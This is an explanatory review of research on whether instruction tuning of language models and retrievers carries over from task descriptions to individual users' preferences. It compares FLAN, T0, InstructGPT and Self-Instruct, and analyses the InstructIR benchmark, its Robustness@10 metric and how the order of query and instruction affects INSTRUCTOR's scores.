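# Does instruction tuning carry over from task descriptions to individual users' preferences?

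## Task descriptions and per-query preferences

In instruction tuning, a developer takes a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and trains it for a much shorter time on written instructions paired with desired outputs. The aim is for the model to follow plain requests, including ones that were not in the training data.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) gave an early definition of instruction tuning in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They took 62 existing datasets, for tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and question answering, and wrote ten instruction templates for each. A translation example might open with "Please translate this sentence to French", followed by the sentence, and the model learned to produce the French. To test the tuned model, FLAN, on types of task it had never trained on, they sorted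 the datasets into twelve clusters by task type and held out a whole cluster at a time. For example, when they tested whether FLAN could decide if one sentence follows from another, its tuning had included no dataset of that type.

Wei and colleagues therefore measured generalisation from one task to another, and each of their templates still described a task for an entire dataset. People who type requests into a search engine or a chatbot often have narrower preferences that may apply only to a single request. Success on a new task does not show whether a model will respect those preferences.

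### One query, two kinds of instruction

A retriever is a model that ranks documents by how well they match a query, and many retrievers now accept an instruction along with the query. A task-level instruction describes one task and stays the same for every query in a dataset. For example, "Retrieve a Wikipedia paragraph that answers this question" would work equally well for queries about the causes of climate change, Tudor kings, or knee surgery.

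In *INSTRUCTIR*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2024) motivate their benchmark with the example of a user who is writing a blog post for children. Articles that are easy to understand will help this user more than a scientific paper will. A consultant preparing a report on emissions might type the same query and want the paper. A per-query instruction is written for one query and states what the user wants from it. When Oh and colleagues had GPT-4 write such instructions, their prompt required that each scenario "shouldn't be applicable to other queries in general", which comes close to defining the term.

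According to *Every Clause Counts* (2026), early work on instructions in retrieval used them to describe the task, and later benchmarks tested instructions that change what counts as relevant for a single query. The two kinds differ in length, scope and content. In *FOLLOWIR*, Weller, Chang and colleagues (2024) describe early retrievers' instructions as typically under ten words long, one to a dataset, and confined to the format of the task, the size of the document and its broad domain. Oh and colleagues report that the training instructions of one early retriever averaged about 12 tokens (words or pieces of words), while their own user-specific instructions averaged about 64.

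These differences usually occur together, but they don't have to. If the instruction "find passages a child could read" is applied to every query in a dataset, it has the scope of a task description but expresses a preference about the reader. This also happens in real training data. One dataset used to train TART, an early instruction-tuned retriever, has an instruction to find a medical summary "written in a simple language so that my patient can understand". The instruction specifies a reader and a purpose, and a doctor could easily have written it with one patient in mind. It is still a task-level instruction, because instructions are classified by scope and this one applies to the whole dataset.

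A model trained on that dataset may have learned to respect a reader's needs, or it may have learned only to give simple summaries of medical paragraphs. Either would work in training, because every correct answer is a simple text and the same paragraph never appears with a different reader and a different correct answer. The medical habit would not help with a query about the climate.

Task descriptions and per-query preferences can also be confused when a user's wish is part of the query rather than an instruction. *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) sorts search benchmarks into those with a shared instruction and those with per-query instructions, and puts ExcluIR and NevIR in the shared group. In both, the query contains the exclusion or negation (e.g. "causes of climate change other than transport"), and a single short instruction covers the whole dataset.

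If a model tuned on task descriptions does badly with a 64-token account of someone's job and hobbies, the cause might be the length of the account, its unfamiliar content, or the fact that the right answer now depends on the instruction. A comparison that changes all three at once cannot isolate the cause.

### How a retriever learns from instructions

Most of the retrievers in these experiments are bi-encoders. A bi-encoder turns the query and the document into separate vectors (lists of numbers, also known as embeddings) and compares them. Asai, Schick and colleagues (2022), in *Task-aware Retrieval with Instructions*, the paper that introduced TART, write the score for instruction $t$, query $q$ and document $d$ as

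$$s(t,q,d) = E([t;q])^{T}\,E(d),$$

where $E$ is the model that produces the vectors and $[t;q]$ is the instruction joined to the query. The document's vector does not depend on the user's instruction. That is what makes the design fast, since a search company can compute vectors for millions of documents in advance. It also means that an instruction can act only by moving the query's vector. The children's article and the scientific paper stay where they are, and "for children" has to shift the query toward the one and away from the other.

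A reranker reads the query and the document together, so it can check each document against the instruction directly. Running one over millions of documents would take far too long, so in practice a fast retriever selects a short list for the reranker to reorder. TART has both a retriever version and a reranker version. The reranker version reorders the top 100 documents from another retriever and cannot recover any that the retriever left out.

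Training pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. Each example has a query, a document that matches it ($d^{+}$, the positive) and a set of documents that do not (the negatives). The usual objective is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(t,q,d^{+})/\gamma}}{\sum_{d} e^{s(t,q,d)/\gamma}},$$

where the sum runs over the positive and all the negatives, and $\gamma$ is a small constant, the temperature, that sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in score. Suppose that the positive scores 0.80 and a single negative scores 0.78. With a temperature of 0.01 the fraction is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If the two scores change places, the loss jumps to 2.13. Training adjusts the model to make the loss smaller.

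The choice of negatives therefore determines what the model has to learn. If the positive is a children's article on climate change and the negatives are passages about mortgages and armadillos, the model can drive the loss almost to zero by matching the topic, without using the instruction. If the negatives include a technical paper on climate change, matching the topic is no longer enough. A document like this, which fits the query but violates the instruction, is called an instruction negative.

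In *One Embedder, Any Task*, Su, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained INSTRUCTOR, a bi-encoder from the same year as TART, on 330 datasets with task-level instructions. They took 300 from Super-NaturalInstructions, an existing collection of language tasks with written definitions, and 30 from collections that already contained matching pairs. They wrote the instructions for those 30 by hand, using a fixed template that gives the domain, the type of text and the objective, as in "Represent the Wikipedia question for retrieving supporting documents". Documents have their own instruction, also fixed for each dataset. Each dataset therefore generally has one description. The main exception is MS MARCO, a large set of web-search questions, which the team divided by topic into 30 groups so that each group's instruction could name its domain.

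The Super-NaturalInstructions tasks came without negatives, so Su and colleagues constructed them. For many tasks they looked for pairs of examples with similar inputs and dissimilar outputs. Two film reviews with nearly the same wording but opposite verdicts would make a good negative pair for sentiment classification. What counts as a match therefore depends on the task, not just the topic. The team also drew each training batch from a single dataset so that the model couldn't identify negatives by their task alone. But the construction never compares two users with the same query. The closest task to a reader's preference is finding simplified versions of Wikipedia sentences, which supplies 5,000 of roughly 1.4 million training examples.

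Asai and colleagues built TART's training data from retrieval datasets and other language datasets that they could recast as retrieval. They screened more than 60 candidates and kept 37, with over five million examples. Each dataset has 3.5 instructions on average and at most eight, so TART doesn't strictly use one instruction per dataset, but all of a dataset's instructions describe the same task. Each instruction specifies an intent (how the document should relate to the query), a domain and a unit of text. In the Wikipedia instruction above, the intent is to answer the question, the domain is Wikipedia and the unit is a paragraph.

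They also added "instruction-unfollowing" negatives, which they found by running a query against the document collection of a different task. If the instruction calls for an informative reply in a conversation about armadillos, a Wikipedia paragraph about armadillos becomes a negative. Without these negatives in training, TART's reranker did worse on a test that pooled the documents of several tasks, but the loss did not show on BEIR, a standard set of search benchmarks, where it did about as well as before.

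Retrievers trained on task descriptions learned to distinguish kinds of document, such as a question from an answer or a code snippet from a tutorial. A technical paragraph and a simple paragraph from the same encyclopedia count as the same kind. This limitation mattered at least for INSTRUCTOR, which Oh and colleagues found ranked documents worse under user-specific instructions than the retriever it was built from.

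If each dataset has its own description, a model can use the description as a label, which is another reason to doubt that task-level training teaches it to read instructions closely. When Su and colleagues replaced their instructions with bare dataset names, the trained model still beat the retriever they had started from, though full instructions did better. In a similar comparison on FLAN, Wei and colleagues found that dataset names worked far worse than written instructions on new task types. These results are broadly consistent with labels helping a model tell familiar tasks apart but helping little with new ones. Neither experiment varied what an individual user wanted.

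### Three meanings of "generalises"

When someone claims that instruction tuning generalises to per-query instructions, they could mean any of the following:

1. The model still works. Give it a per-query instruction, and the ranking or the answer remains good.
2. The output changes when the instruction changes.
3. The output changes in the way the user asked.

The first is the easiest to show and the least informative. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tried more than 30 prompt templates on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models learned as fast with many irrelevant or misleading prompts as with good ones, and instruction-tuned models often predicted well from bad prompts with no examples. A plausible explanation is that models can infer the task from the input, since two sentences shown with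 a choice of labels leave little for an instruction to add.

The same pattern holds for current search models, which can score well without a sensible instruction. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, gave eight embedding models 47 different instructions for a set of science questions. Some instructions concerned retrieval, others concerned unrelated work such as clustering, and one was random keystrokes. The retrieval instructions scored significantly higher as a group in seven of the eight models, but they took only 14 to 57 percent of the top places, depending on the model. For Octen-Embedding-8B, one of the best performers, the random keystrokes were among the top instructions.

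Myntti and colleagues trace this to the tests, which seldom include an on-topic text of the wrong kind. A retriever that ignores "find the answer" and looks for similar text will usually still find the answer, because nothing else in the collection is on the same topic. When they added a paraphrase of each question to the collection, the models often ranked it above the answer, despite the instruction. Further training with such paraphrases as negatives helped substantially. Models are therefore being asked to follow per-query preferences when they can struggle even with task-level instructions, which are simpler.

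Evidence for the second meaning has to come from comparing outputs. *Can Instructed Retrieval Models Really Support Exploration?* (2026) does this for GritLM-7B, the best instructed retriever in its tests. Replacing an instruction about a particular aspect of the topic with a generic one left ranking quality about the same. But p-MRR, which measures whether documents move the right way in the ranking when the instruction changes, was near zero. The generic instruction would have looked like an adequate substitute if judged by ranking quality alone.

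However, a retriever can change its ranking in response to an instruction without following it. Someone who asks for "nothing technical" about climate change might get more technical articles than before, because the word "technical" in the input matches them. Weller and colleagues found that many retrievers use instructions largely as a source of keywords. Such a model satisfies the second meaning but not the third, which is the one users care about.

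A model should return the same articles for "Nothing technical, please" and "keep it non-technical", because the two requests mean the same thing. Su and colleagues tested for this kind of stability by writing five versions of each evaluation instruction ("finance query" in one, "financial question" in another) and measuring the performance gap between the best and the worst. Including the 300 Super-NaturalInstructions datasets in training made the gap much smaller. A small gap is desirable, but a ranker that ignored instructions entirely would have no gap, since it would return the same list for every version. Stability under rewording is therefore evidence of following instructions only if the same model also responds to changes in meaning.

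*When Direction Matters* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests both requirements together. For a query about forests and climate, an analogous pair of instructions would ask how clearing forests affects the climate and how a changing climate affects forests. The two requests share nearly all their words but call for different documents. Each request comes in two wordings, and the model earns credit only if it ranks the right document first for all four instructions. Guessing succeeds one time in sixteen, while a ranker that ignores the instructions never succeeds.

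### Scoring a ranking

Search is convenient for such tests because the right answer to each instruction can be fixed in advance. A chat model asked for an explanation that suits eight-year-olds could give countless good responses, and somebody has to judge its response afterward. In search, the documents already exist, so the builder of a benchmark can mark the children's article as correct for the blogger and the scientific paper as correct for the consultant, then score the results automatically. The query and the documents can also stay the same while the instruction varies, so any change in the ranking must come from the instruction. However, search tests only selection, and a model that can find a text for children may be unable to write one.

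The most common score is nDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Each relevant document contributes its relevance divided by $\log_2(r+1)$, where $r$ is its rank, and the total is then divided by the total for the best possible order. With a single relevant document the best possible total is 1, so the score is simply

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

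for ranks 1 to 10, and zero below that. Reciprocal rank, $1/r$, is a simpler alternative and the ingredient from which Weller and colleagues build p-MRR. It falls faster:

| Rank of the relevant document | nDCG@10 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.631 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.315 | 0.125 |

Many papers multiply nDCG by 100, so that 0.631 appears as 63.1.

Averaging these scores can make a model that ignores instructions look better than it is. Suppose that eight people send the climate query, each with a different instruction and a different correct document, and that a ranker that ignores instructions returns the same list to all of them, with the eight documents in the first eight places. The person whose document is ranked first gets a perfect score of 1, and the person whose document is ranked eighth gets 0.315. The average over all eight people is 0.49.

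## InstructGPT against FLAN and T0 on customers' requests

By the end of 2021 there was good evidence that instruction tuning carries over from one research task to another. With the best of its templates, FLAN beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither saw worked examples. Wei and colleagues also found that performance on held-out tasks generally improved as they trained on more types of task. It had not levelled off at seven types, the most they tried in that experiment.

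T0 appeared a month after FLAN and used much the same method. For *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) asked other researchers to help rewrite public datasets as prompts, and collected about 12 prompts per dataset. With 11 billion parameters, T0 matched or beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, all from types of task it had never trained on. Training on more prompts per dataset also made its scores less sensitive to how a prompt was worded. But the extra prompts were mostly new ways of stating the same task, so they taught T0 little about people who want different things.

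The tests also required only a narrow kind of answer. Sanh and colleagues scored T0 by accuracy on every held-out dataset. When a question came with a list of options, they took the one to which T0 assigned the highest probability as its answer, so T0 could do well on these questions without writing a sentence.

### OpenAI's comparison

OpenAI had access to something that academic groups mostly lacked, which was a supply of requests from customers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used these requests to build and test InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that they trained in three steps:

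1. About 40 contractors, known as labelers, wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Labelers ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

To compare FLAN and T0 with InstructGPT, the team fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on FLAN's data and, separately, on about a million examples from the largest version of T0's data, so all the models had the same base. The team also used the reward model to pick the best saved version of each, which helped FLAN and T0 somewhat on this test. More training on the same data probably wouldn't have changed much, since the FLAN model's reward score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

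The test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Labelers compared each model's answers with those of the same baseline, a GPT-3 model that had been through only the first of the three training steps. A model whose answers were preferred as often as the baseline's would have a win rate of 50%.

| Model | Training after GPT-3 | Win rate against the supervised-only model |
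|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Labelers' answers, then labelers' preferences | 73.4% |
| FLAN version | Public datasets rewritten as instructions | 29.8% |
| T0 version | Public datasets rewritten as instructions | 26.8% |

In direct comparisons, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Instruction tuning on public datasets still helped, since both versions scored higher than plain GPT-3 and about as high as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt in front of the customer's request.

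Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, researchers tend to build datasets for tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, it is hard to build public datasets that cover the variety of things real users type. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) similarly concludes that the FLAN and T0 data do not fully represent how people use deployed models.

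Both reasons are plausible, but they concern which tasks people bring to a model, and a model could fail at unfamiliar tasks yet have no trouble with individual preferences. If the mix of uses is the main cause, FLAN and T0 should lose mostly on writing and do better on classification, but the overall win rates can't show whether this happens.

### The supervised-only comparison

InstructGPT's win over FLAN and T0 is weak evidence about the effect of instruction data, because InstructGPT was also trained on human preferences. Many of those preferences came from the same labelers who then judged the answers. A fairer comparison is with the supervised-only model, which learned from written examples as FLAN and T0 did.

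The supervised-only model still won comfortably. The FLAN and T0 versions had win rates of 27% and 30% against it, a wider gap than the paper's introduction suggests when it calls them "slightly worse". Measured in points from 50%, switching from FLAN's data to labelers' answers mattered about as much as the later preference training. The quantity of data can't explain this, because the supervised-only model saw far fewer examples, even after 16 passes through its 12,725 prompts, than the 896,000 used for the chosen FLAN version.

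InstructGPT had an advantage in this comparison. Its training data included some prompts from the same platform as the test prompts, and the labelers who judged the answers belonged to the team that had written its training examples. Ouyang and colleagues partly checked for this by hiring a second group of labelers who had produced no training data. This group also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, so the models had learned more than one group's preferences.

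Labelers, rather than customers, wrote almost nine in ten of the prompts in the supervised data. Some of the labelers' prompts are task-level instructions, with one general instruction followed by several example queries and answers. The comparison is therefore between a varied collection of everyday tasks and a collection of research tasks, both of which contain task-level instructions.

Training on customers' requests also lowered scores on SQuAD, a public test of reading comprehension. Plain GPT-3 scored 64.3 without worked examples, and the supervised-only model scored 57.7. InstructGPT scored 59.9, but only because the team had mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. Without that text, it scored 43.7.

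Some evidence suggests that InstructGPT generalised more widely. It could often follow instructions in French or answer questions about code, although such prompts were rare in its training. Ouyang and colleagues showed this with selected examples and did not measure how often it happened.

### Self-Instruct's 252 instructions

A second experiment reached a similar result without OpenAI's customers or labelers. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own output. They began with 175 handwritten tasks, prompted GPT-3 to generate more, and filtered out near-duplicates and obvious failures, which left about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 examples.

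For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on 50,000 examples from T0's data, and on another 50,000 from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 1,600 tasks (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022). The standard split of its English portion has 757 tasks for training and 119 of other types for testing, according to *Differentiable Instruction Optimization for Cross-Task Generalization* (2023).

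On those 119 tasks, the model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions did best, with a ROUGE-L score of 49.5. ROUGE-L measures how much of the word sequence in a reference answer also appears in the model's answer. The Self-Instruct model scored 39.9, the T0-trained model scored 37.9, and GPT-3 without any tuning scored 6.8.

The team then wrote 252 new instructions, each with a single example, for tasks people might want help with, such as emails, social media and programming. Two of the people who wrote the instructions rated the answers from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid) without knowing which model had produced each one. They agreed well on which answers were acceptable.

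Here the order reversed, and the Self-Instruct model beat both the T0-trained model and the Super-NaturalInstructions model by a large margin. Counting A and B ratings as acceptable, it came within 5 percentage points of an early InstructGPT that OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations. It did this even though its training data was poor. Only 54% of the 200 examples that one researcher checked were valid in every part. Preference training can't explain the reversal either, since the Self-Instruct, T0-trained and Super-NaturalInstructions models had none.

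The test did favour Self-Instruct somewhat. The researchers and their labmates wrote the 175 starting tasks, and some of the same researchers wrote the 252 test instructions. By the team's measure, the starting tasks were closer in wording to those instructions than to the Super-NaturalInstructions test tasks. Still, a model can clearly be the best of a group at unseen research tasks and fall well behind on everyday ones. Other researchers have kept using the 252 instructions to check for this, including in *REFINE-AF* (2025).

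### Later training on user-like requests

By 2023, several public datasets of user-like requests existed. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, compared them with the older collections by fine-tuning Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on each dataset separately. They tested each resulting model on 805 open-ended instructions, including the 252 from Self-Instruct. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than one from Davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model. They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

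| Training data | Source | Average answer length in training (tokens) | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Research datasets | 39 | 49.7 | 4.2% |
| Flan V2 | Research datasets | 31 | 50.6 | 3.2% |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 29 | 30.4 | 5.0% |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 65 | 45.0 | 21.9% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | Davinci-003 instructions, GPT-4 answers | 162 | 46.9 | 63.1% |
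| Open Assistant | People | 213 | 43.3 | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | Users' prompts, answers from various models | 358 | 49.3 | 70.5% |

Models trained on Flan V2 and ShareGPT scored nearly the same on MMLU, but the Flan V2 model won 3% of the open-ended comparisons while the ShareGPT model won 70%. This initially looks like the InstructGPT result with a larger gap.

Much of the difference may come from the answers in the training data, though. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca share the same 52,002 instructions, and replacing the answers with GPT-4's raised the win rate from 22% to 63%. The Self-Instruct data, which pairs everyday instructions with short, unreliable answers, did barely better than the research datasets. As a judge, GPT-4 also tends to favour long and varied answers. Wang, Ivison and colleagues found that its verdicts correlated strongly with the number of different tokens a model produced.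 Training on user-like data did produce models that gave fuller answers to everyday requests, but we can't tell from these win rates how much of the gain came from the requests themselves.

### A user's request and a user's preference

Real requests often include preferences. One of the sample prompts that Ouyang and colleagues modelled on customers' use, "Summarize this for a second-grade student", is close to the request for a children's article on climate change. About a quarter of the prompts used to train the reward model contained explicit constraints. InstructGPT met constraints such as a two-paragraph limit more often than GPT-3 did, but its performance fell when a prompt contained several at once.

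Nobody asked for the same text to be summarized for different readers, so a model could write every summary in simple language and still do well, as with TART's medical summaries.

Self-Instruct's test has the same limitation, and many of its instructions are barely personal. "Make a list of the pros and cons of the given decision" would suit any decision, so it is a task-level instruction that comes with one example. When an instruction did include a preference, the model could fail to follow it. For example, one instruction was to outline a blog post about last-minute gifts in a relaxed and casual tone. The Self-Instruct model produced three headings, for an introduction, a list of gift ideas and a conclusion, and the rater gave it a C.

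Preferences that users leave unstated are harder still, because the reward model has no way to represent them. For each pair of ranked answers, its training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the labeler preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. Nothing in the formula stands for the person asking. Suppose that 100 people type "explain climate change", and that 60 would prefer a simple explanation and 40 a technical one. If labelers' choices reflect that split, the reward model learns to score the simple explanation higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model toward the simple explanation for all 100.

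If the other 40 say that they want technical detail, $x$ changes and the reward can change with it. But the reward model has to learn this from comparisons in which a stated wish affected the ranking, and the labelers were guessing what someone else wanted. They agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the average labeler's preference may be the wrong target, and suggest training models that can adapt to particular groups' preferences. Janus, a later chat model, was trained on a broad collection of written preferences. The IFBench benchmark tests whether models follow kinds of constraint that are new to them.

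## InstructIR, where one search query comes from many users

InstructIR, a search benchmark that Oh and colleagues released in 2024, keeps a query fixed while changing the user behind it, which the experiments on InstructGPT and Self-Instruct never did. It has 1,267 queries, each with about eight imaginary users who want different things, and a different correct passage for each user.

Oh and colleagues asked whether retrievers tuned on task descriptions would serve these users well. Their main finding was that INSTRUCTOR did worse than GTR, the retriever it was built from. But they got this result by placing the user's instruction before the query, and INSTRUCTOR does better than GTR when the query comes first.

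### How GPT-4 wrote the users

The queries come from MS MARCO, so real people typed them into a search engine. From a pool of 6,980, Oh and colleagues chose 1,743 that were neither very short nor very long and that had exactly one passage marked as correct. GPT-4 then did most of the work:

1. For each query, it wrote ten scenarios in the first person. A scenario might give the user's job, location, hobbies or reason for searching, or the sort of document they wanted.
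2. It rewrote the query's original passage to suit each scenario. The prompt told it to paraphrase the scenario and not to repeat its keywords.
3. It rated how relevant each rewritten passage was to the query. Then it read a scenario alongside several passages written for the same query and tried to pick out the right one.

Of 16,157 pairs of scenario and passage, 15,669 passed the relevance check and 11,992 passed the picking test. Oh and colleagues kept the pairs that passed both, then dropped any query with six or fewer remaining users, which left 9,906 users, or 7.8 per query on average. The retrievers search 16,072 passages, made up of the rewritten ones and roughly 6,000 others from MS MARCO.

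One of the queries is "what is the annual fee for spirit", meaning Spirit Airlines. Its users include a frequent traveller on a budget, a travel agent, a college student and a human resources manager planning a company's travel. The travel agent's passage gives a fee of $59 and discusses how to compare airlines. The manager's passage is about corporate membership and doesn't give a figure. The traveller and the student get passages with nearly the same content: the credit card costs $59 a year, the first year is free, and a customer has to spend $5,900 a year to offset the fee. The student could use either passage, but only the one written for the student counts as correct.

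Ten people checked a sample covering about 8% of the queries, with three people judging each user. They found every scenario plausible for a searcher and about 97% of them natural for the query. They also chose the best of three passages written for the same query, and their majority choice matched the benchmark's answer 76.5% of the time. Guessing would match it a third of the time, so they could clearly connect a scenario to its passage. But in nearly a quarter of cases, they preferred a passage meant for another user. Some of these choices may be careless mistakes, but the Spirit passages suggest that in other cases two passages suit the user about equally well.

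### Robustness@10

A retriever that serves most people well and a few people very badly can still have a high average. Oh and colleagues therefore introduced Robustness@10, which scores each query by its worst-served user. They take the nDCG@10 of every user who shares a query, keep the lowest, and average these lowest scores over all the queries:

$$\text{Robustness@10} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\ \min_{i\in I_q}\ \text{nDCG@10}(q,i),$$

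where $Q$ is the set of queries and $I_q$ is the set of instructions that come with query $q$. Like nDCG, the result usually appears multiplied by 100.

Robustness is easiest to interpret next to the score of an instruction-blind ranker, meaning one that ignores instructions. In the earlier climate example, a ranker of this kind put eight users' documents in the first eight places and averaged 0.49. The average stays the same if the eight documents change places with one another, and somebody's document is always eighth, so the lowest score is always 0.315. Oh and colleagues don't give a baseline of this kind. The figures below are calculations from the formulas, not measurements:

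| What happens to eight users with the same query | Average nDCG@10 | Robustness@10 |
|---|---|---|
| The ranker ignores them, and their passages fill ranks 1 to 8 | 49.4 | 31.5 |
| Every user's passage comes second | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Seven passages come first and one misses the top ten | 87.5 | 0 |

With eight users, an instruction-blind ranker can't score higher than the first row, and its scores fall if any other passage gets into the top eight. The limits drop somewhat as the number of users grows, from 52.0 and 33.3 with seven users to 45.4 and 28.9 with ten.

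The last row shows that a model can use the instructions and still have low Robustness, since one complete miss brings a query's score to zero. An average nDCG well above 49 is better evidence that the instruction had some effect, because a ranker that doesn't use instructions couldn't score that high.

### Results with the instruction first

Oh and colleagues tested twelve retrievers, none of which had trained on InstructIR. They put the user's instruction before the query and treated the two as a single input. These are some of the results:

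| Retriever | Tuned on task-level instructions? | Average nDCG@10 | Robustness@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-blind limit (calculated) | – | 49.4 | 31.5 |
| BM25 | No | 76.0 | 26.9 |
| ColBERT-v2.0 | No | 68.5 | 14.2 |
| GTR-XL | No | 75.2 | 38.3 |
| INSTRUCTOR-XL | Yes | 48.6 | 21.5 |
| Contriever | No | 84.9 | 47.4 |
| TART (retriever version) | Yes | 84.8 | 47.5 |
| RepLLaMA | No | 87.6 | 52.6 |
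| E5-Mistral | Yes | 86.3 | 55.4 |

BM25 is an old method that scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words. It doesn't interpret instructions, yet its average of 76.0 is far higher than an instruction-blind ranker could reach. The words of the scenario evidently helped it find the right passage for most users. Its Robustness is below the instruction-blind limit because it did very badly for some users. ColBERT, which compares query and document token by token, shows the same pattern more strongly.

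INSTRUCTOR-XL scored below the limit on both measures, so a retriever that ignored the user and placed the eight passages at the top could have beaten it. The two smaller versions did about as badly. All three scored well below the GTR models of the same size. Larger versions of INSTRUCTOR did slightly worse, while GTR's Robustness improved with size. Oh and colleagues suggest that INSTRUCTOR had overfitted to task descriptions, which are much shorter than InstructIR's instructions.

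But after the tuning, INSTRUCTOR still did slightly better than GTR on 15 ordinary retrieval datasets. Su and colleagues found that the 335-million-parameter version scored 47.6 to the matching GTR's 47.4, and INSTRUCTOR-XL scored 49.3 to GTR-XL's 48.0. So the problem had to do with InstructIR or the way the test entered its instructions.

TART, by contrast, scores almost the same as Contriever, the model it started from. By this test, its training on task-level instructions neither helped nor harmed its handling of individual users.

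E5-Mistral has the best Robustness in the table, and Oh and colleagues take this as a sign that large, instruction-tuned models work best. But RepLLaMA, which had no instruction tuning, is only 3 points behind in Robustness and has a slightly higher average. Both models have 7 billion parameters, but they started from different language models and were trained on different data, so the gap in Robustness is weak evidence about the effect of instruction tuning.

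Retrievers with no instruction tuning can do this well because GPT-4 wrote each correct passage to reflect a particular scenario. A retriever that reads the scenario and the query as one long text and looks for a passage with similar content will often find the right one, even if it doesn't recognise that part of the text is a request.

### Results with the query first

Oh and colleagues also ran the retrievers with the query first and the user's instruction after it. They report how much each score changed. Adding the changes to the original scores gives these values for Robustness:

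| Model size | GTR, instruction first | INSTRUCTOR, instruction first | GTR, query first | INSTRUCTOR, query first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 34.1 | 23.7 | 31.4 | 40.8 |
| Large | 37.6 | 22.1 | 35.6 | 56.8 |
| XL | 38.3 | 21.5 | 35.8 | 44.8 |

With the query first, INSTRUCTOR beats GTR at every size. Its average nDCG rises from about 49 to between 83 and 90, while GTR's is between 71 and 75. GTR does slightly better with the instruction first, but INSTRUCTOR still scores higher at all three sizes when each model uses its better order. INSTRUCTOR's scores also no longer decline with size, since the smallest model now scores lowest.

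The finding that task-level tuning made a retriever worse at serving individual users therefore depends on the order of the text in the input. Oh and colleagues report the effect of order, but they treat it as another sign that INSTRUCTOR generalises badly to users' instructions. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the large gain the same instructions produced when they were put in a different place.

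We shouldn't conclude that task-level instructions taught INSTRUCTOR to follow users' wishes, either. Training on so many datasets might have improved its handling of long inputs even without instructions. Su and colleagues trained a version on the same data without instructions, which would be a natural comparison, but Oh and colleagues didn't include it.

The order of the query and instruction made little difference for TART. Its Robustness score fell by 0.6 points when the query came first, and stayed close to Contriever's, at 46.9 compared with 45.1.

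BM25's result in the order experiment looks wrong. BM25 ignores word order, so moving the instruction shouldn't affect it, yet its Robustness fell by 17.6 points and its average nDCG by 14.7. Something other than order must have differed between its two runs. INSTRUCTOR's nDCG gains of 33 to 41 points were more than twice as large as BM25's drop, but an independent check is still useful.

*A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (Velev, 2026) compares 33 retrievers with the user's instruction added after the query. INSTRUCTOR-large had a Robustness of 56.2 and GTR-large had 37.6, so INSTRUCTOR's advantage over GTR holds in at least one reasonable setup.

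### Why INSTRUCTOR did badly with the instruction first

The length and content of the instructions can't be the main cause, because INSTRUCTOR does well in one of the two orders with the same words about the same person. Unfamiliarity with the order can't be the cause either, because INSTRUCTOR does badly with the instruction first, which is the order Su and colleagues used throughout training.

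A more likely cause is the way INSTRUCTOR forms its vector. The model first produces a vector for each token, which partly reflects the other tokens in the input. Su and colleagues then average only the vectors of the text's tokens, leaving out those of the instruction, to get one vector for the whole input. *Pretrained Models*, part of the documentation for the Sentence Transformers software library, which runs these models, confirms this.

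The instruction can still affect the final vector by changing the vectors of the query's tokens. But an InstructIR query averages only five or six words, and the user's job, purpose and preferences would all have to affect the final vector through those words. INSTRUCTOR had little training in this because its task descriptions were short.

If this explanation is right, INSTRUCTOR should have behaved almost like an instruction-blind ranker, and its scores fit that well. Its average nDCG was 50.4, 48.8 and 48.6 at the three sizes, against a calculated limit of about 49 for such a ranker. Its Robustness was 22 to 24, below the limit of 31.5, but a few misses would account for this. If the eighth passage dropped out of the top ten for three in ten queries, Robustness would fall to about 22, but average nDCG would fall only to about 48.

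When the query came first, the average probably included the user's words. Oh and colleagues don't describe how their code handled this step, so this explanation is an inference.

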